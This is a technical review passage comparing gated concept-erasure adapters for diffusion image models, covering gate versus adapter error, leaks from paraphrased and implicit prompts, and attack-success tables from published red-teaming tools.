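In an appendix to *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong and colleagues split a gated adapter's error into these two parts. Let Y be 1 if a prompt calls for the target and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the core that the adapter has learned for that prompt, and C* the core that would erase the target correctly. The adapter applies gC where it should apply YC*, and the difference is

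gC − YC* = (g − Y)C* + g(C − C*)

The first term is the gate's error and the second is the adapter's. For example, if the cores are single numbers, with C* = 1 and C = 0.8 on a target prompt, the error with the gate fully open is −0.2, all of it from the adapter. With the gate at 0.1, the error is −0.92, of which −0.9 comes from the gate. The second term shrinks as g falls, so when the gate is nearly shut, the total error shows little about how good the adapter is.

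Two checks would help show whether the gate or the adapter caused a leak. The first is to record the gate's value on each prompt that leaked. The second is to generate the image again from the same prompt and random seed, with the gate fixed at 1. If the target disappears, the gate caused the leak, and if it stays, the adapter is too weak.

The main results for the gated methods report how often the target appears, but not which images it appears in or the gate values for those images. In GRACE, Gong and colleagues analyse how the quantity behind the gate evolves, and Wu and colleagues' 21% is a rate over activations. Neither is a substitute for a list of the leaking images with their gate values.

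Some ablations give a rough idea of how often the gate fails to open. In GLoCE's test with 50 celebrities, the detector recognised the target in 7 of 600 images with the gate and in 4 without it. If those 4 are among the 7, the gate caused three failures and the erasure step caused four. But every prompt in that test names the target, and the original model had drawn the target's face clearly, so the gate should rarely fail to open there.

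*Gaussian Core LoRA* tested the radius on violent scenes and found that widening the clusters beyond the 95% setting barely reduced the number of flagged images. The remaining leaks therefore look like failures of the adapter. However, Gong and colleagues fitted the radius to prompts built from templates, and some test prompts may lie far beyond even the widest setting.

GRACE gives a clearer example of too little erasure. A U-Net has a first group of layers that shrinks the image features, a middle group, and a last group that enlarges them again. Gong and colleagues put adapters in different groups of layers and measured how often nudity still appeared.

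| Layers with adapters | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| None | 62.71% |
| First group only | 41.8% |
| Middle group only | 24.7% |
| Last group only | 16.8% |
| Middle and last groups | 0.0% |

The same gating rule applied throughout, so most of the difference probably comes from where the adapters could act. But each layer computes its own gate, and the gates in the first group may also open less.

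### Paraphrases and SPM's two scores

SPM usually gives a token score of zero to a paraphrase that never names the target, so only the sentence score sets the adapter's strength.

In the Van Gogh example, the sentence score was only 0.46 even with the painter's name in the prompt. Without the words "in the style of Van Gogh", the prompt would share no token with the target, and the sentence score would presumably fall too. The adapter would then run at less than half strength, although the model might still produce an image close to his style. Lyu and colleagues give no score for the shortened prompt.

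The regulator can reduce the effect further, because SPM multiplies the gate by the regulator's response. If the gate is 0.4 and the regulator responds half as strongly as it does to the name, the adapter has a fifth of its intended effect.

Latent anchoring adds to the problem because it mostly preserves encodings far from the target's, which may include the encoding of a paraphrase. The gate and the training loss are both weakest on target prompts whose encodings lie far from that of the target's name.

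The name the service chooses for the target also matters. If each word is one token, the prompt "Mickey on a parade float" has a token score of 1 when the target is "Mickey" and 0.5 when it is "Mickey Mouse". The prompt "a cartoon mouse in red shorts" has a score of 0 for "Mickey" and 0.5 for "Mickey Mouse". For *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, the prompt "Hokusai's great wave" matches only two of the title's five words.

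A gate could use the highest score over several names for the same target, which would catch more of these prompts but also match more harmless ones. CPE left fewer exposed body parts when it erased three related words as well as "nudity", but each word also added more erasure, so the gate may not explain all of the improvement.

### Steeper gates leak more completely

Gaussian Core LoRA's gate measures the distance between a prompt's encoding and clusters of target prompts. A paraphrase whose encoding falls inside a cluster opens the gate even if it shares no words with the target's name.

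The gate closes quickly outside the clusters. A target prompt 1.5 times as far from a cluster's center as the cluster's edge gets a gate value of about 0.08. SPM's gate would still apply 30% of the adapter to a paraphrase with a sentence score of 0.3. A steep gate protects unrelated prompts better than SPM's continuous scale, but it erases almost nothing when it misses a target prompt.

The radius also excludes some target prompts by design. At the usual setting of 95%, about one in twenty of the target prompts used to fit a cluster lies outside its edge, where the gate is below 0.5 unless another cluster covers the prompt. Gong and colleagues chose 90% for hate and harassment because those prompts are less spread out. The ungated Prototype-Guided method left fewer flagged images than the gated adapter in both of these categories and one other, but the difference for hate and for harassment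 was only two images in 400, too small to attribute to the tighter gate.

The same paper proves a limit on how much the adapter can disturb a harmless prompt:

change in output ≤ g (1 + η) ‖B‖ ‖A‖ ‖u‖

Here u is the layer's input, A and B are the shared adapter matrices, and η is the limit on the core's adjustment, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Because the adjustment is limited, the output barely changes when the gate g is near zero. This also holds for target prompts, so if the gate is nearly shut on one, the adapter cannot erase the concept there.

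Gong and colleagues also show that small changes to a prompt's encoding cause only small changes in how the adapter weighs the clusters. They note that this doesn't guarantee robustness to large adversarial changes.

Lee and colleagues' *Concept Pinpoint Eraser* (CPE) addresses missed openings by using alternating training to make its gate open for more than the target's plain name.

### Gates that depend on the picture

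A feature gate responds to what the model is drawing, so it can open even if the prompt doesn't mention the target. If a description of a cartoon mouse leads the model to draw Mickey, the image tokens should still resemble Mickey's. The comparison in *DSS* supports this, since features from the middle of the network tracked the image more closely than text encodings did.

At the first denoising steps, however, the latent is almost pure noise, so the features carry little information about the subject. GLoCE computes its directions from later steps, and they may not fit the first few as well. If the gate opens only after the target's outline has appeared, the adapter has fewer steps left to remove the target.

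GRACE deliberately delays its adapters. Gong and colleagues trained them on timesteps 400 to 800 of a 1,000-step schedule, where higher numbers mean more noise, to avoid states with too little content or too little room for change. Starting the adapters earlier erased the target better but damaged neighbouring concepts and overall quality, while starting them later risked leaving the target visible. The best starting point varied by concept, and a starting point chosen on ordinary prompts may be too late for an unusual prompt.

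Unusual renderings of the target are a second weakness. GLoCE derives a celebrity's gate from three generated images. If all three are ordinary portraits, tokens may score lower when a prompt asks for the same person as a marble bust or a small figure in a crowd. No published ablation tests this directly.

The third weakness appears when the target is very similar to other concepts. GLoCE sets its threshold from the scores of similar concepts, so the threshold for a dog breed may end up above the scores of the breed itself, and the gate would then stay shut.

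A shut gate could explain why the classifier in the Neighbor-Aware study still recognised most camellias and Chesapeake Bay retrievers after GLoCE was used to erase them. When the gate opens, the adapter replaces almost everything in that region, so it is unlikely to leave so many targets intact. The gate staying shut is therefore the more likely cause, and fixing it at 1 would test this.

### Prompts that lead to unsafe images without saying so

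CPE's explicit-content test uses I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, often without containing any explicit words. One example from Lyu and colleagues asks for a full-body painting of a female model in Victorian times. That prompt shares no token with "nudity", so I2P is a natural test of whether a gate stays shut when it should open.

SPM's 85.3% reduction in detected nudity comes from this test. Stable Diffusion v2, whose developers had filtered unsafe images out of its training data, achieved a reduction of less than 30%. SPM's result depended on its special settings for nudity, including a strength of 2.

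The strength setting makes the result hard to interpret because Lyu and colleagues write it as γ = 2.0, and γ is also their symbol for the gate. They may have doubled the computed gate, so that a prompt with a sentence score of 0.2 would get 0.4. Or they may have fixed γ at 2, which would switch the gate off and give every prompt twice the full effect.

Their failure case on a community model suggests the second reading, that they fixed γ, since the adapter ran at γ = 1.0 until they raised it by hand to 2.0. The formula is unlikely to give a gate of exactly 1 to a prompt that never mentions nudity. If they did fix γ, the 85.3% shows how much the adapter can remove but is not evidence that a prompt gate opens on implicit prompts. The community-model failure would then come from erasure that was too weak, not from a gate that failed to open. Their tables contain no preservation scores for the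 nudity adapter, so the effect of the extra strength on other content is also unknown.

GLoCE's result is stronger. The detector counted 8 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 743 in those from unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. These totals include armpits, bellies and feet, which are often visible in harmless pictures. The second column leaves out these three body parts.

| Model | All exposed parts | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
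|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 743 | 362 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 586 | 262 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 |
| RECE | 89 | 25 |
| GLoCE | 8 | 5 |

GLoCE leaves tokens unchanged when its gate is shut, so the gate must have opened on nearly all the images that would have shown nudity. This is good evidence that feature gates work on prompts that don't name the target. CPE, which uses a learned prompt gate, left 40 detections. Learned prompt gates can therefore also open on most implicit prompts, though CPE missed or under-erased more of them than GLoCE did.

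On everyday captions, Lee and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 30.95 for GLoCE and 31.34 for the unedited model. As with GRACE, these captions barely test how the edit affects harmless pictures with bare skin.

### Attack success rates

Gong and colleagues tested Gaussian Core LoRA against adversarial prompts from three published attacks, which they tuned separately to each edited model. They used 100 prompts per attack and generated four images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 that a safety classifier flagged.

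| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 71.5 | 91.0 | 64.3 |
| ESD-x | 51.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| RECE | 6.5 | 35.0 | 15.5 |
| MACE | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Prototype-Guided | 8.0 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | 2.0 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

Gaussian Core LoRA did best on two attacks and was within three images of the best on the third. Its leak rate averaged 8.8% over the three, compared with 75.6% for the unedited model. Adapted versions of newer models leaked more, averaging 16.5% on SDXL and 14.4% on FLUX, even though unedited SDXL and FLUX leaked less than the older unedited model, at 56.5% and 49.2%.

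The GRACE paper uses SPM as a baseline. Gong and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell and a second attack, Adversarial Search, which works on prompt encodings. The figures are the percentages of images that still showed nudity or the singer Ariana Grande.

| Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, Adversarial Search | Singer, Ring-A-Bell | Singer, Adversarial Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.5 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 89.5 |
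| ESD | 12.0 | 70.0 | 12.5 | 65.0 |
| MACE | 9.0 | 59.5 | 6.5 | 43.5 |
| SPEED | 16.0 | 52.0 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| SPM | 14.5 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 68.0 |
| GRACE | 0.0 | 41.5 | 2.0 | 36.0 |

GRACE resisted both attacks best, but Adversarial Search still recovered nudity in more than 40% of its images. In GRACE's ablation, ordinary prompts had produced no nudity, so a perfect score on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to robustness.

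SPM's results varied a lot with the target. Under Adversarial Search, it ranked second on nudity and last on the singer, who still appeared in 68% of images. These results come closest to an outside test of SPM under attack, but the researchers who produced them have a competing method, and their SPM adapter behaved differently from the one Li and colleagues ran.

The attack scores for Snoopy in the same experiment look unreliable. MACE (23.50) and another baseline, Co-Erasing (23.19), have exactly the same CLIP scores under Ring-A-Bell as on ordinary prompts in another table. ESD's score fell from 25.44 on ordinary prompts to 22.44 under attack, although an attack should make Snoopy easier to recognise.

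The two papers' numbers also can't be combined. Both tested ESD with Ring-A-Bell, but ESD leaked in 51% of images in one paper and 12% in the other. They used different versions of ESD, different ways of detecting unsafe images and possibly different attack settings, any of which could explain part of the gap.

Lee and colleagues also tested GLoCE with red-teaming tools and claim it is much more robust than earlier methods. That would be notable because GLoCE, unlike CPE and RECE, has no adversarial training. A feature gate has a clear advantage here because an attack has to make the model draw the target, which should open the gate. An attack could still succeed if the rendering scores below the gate's threshold or the adapter fails to erase it.

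None of these tests records whether the gate opened during an attack. GRACE's 41.5% could come from gates that stayed shut or from adapters that failed to remove the concept the attack had brought back, and the right fix depends on which it was.

### How far to lower the threshold

How far to lower the gate's threshold depends on how common target prompts are. In GLoCE's threshold sweep, moving from the strictest setting to a looser one cut leakage by 5.33 points but raised spillover by 2.66.

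Suppose those changes applied to 10,000 prompts that name celebrities, 100 of which ask for a target. The looser setting would prevent about 5 leaks and damage about 263 more harmless images, or roughly 50 for each leak prevented. If 1,000 of the prompts asked for a target, it would damage between 4 and 5 more harmless images for each leak prevented. Both ratios are probably too high, because the damage was measured on pictures that also contained a target.

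Every prompt in the sweep names the target, so the sweep can't show how many paraphrases a looser gate would catch. The radius test on violence comes closer to measuring this, and in that test widening the gate soon stopped reducing leaks.

A threshold can't separate prompts that get the same score. If a paraphrase of Van Gogh's style and a request for a Gauguin landscape both score 0.4, SPM's gate opens equally for both, and any cut-off would either miss the paraphrase or alter the Gauguin landscape. Separating them requires a different signal, such as image features, or a gate trained on both kinds of prompt.

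A service can also keep a strict gate and rely on an image checker to catch leaks from either source, although the checker will withhold some harmless images. Lyu and colleagues propose combining their nudity adapter with other safeguards, partly because it does not yet meet their expectations for a safe service. The combination works best when the safeguards fail on different inputs, but a checker built on CLIP may miss some of the same unusual renderings as a gate built on CLIP.
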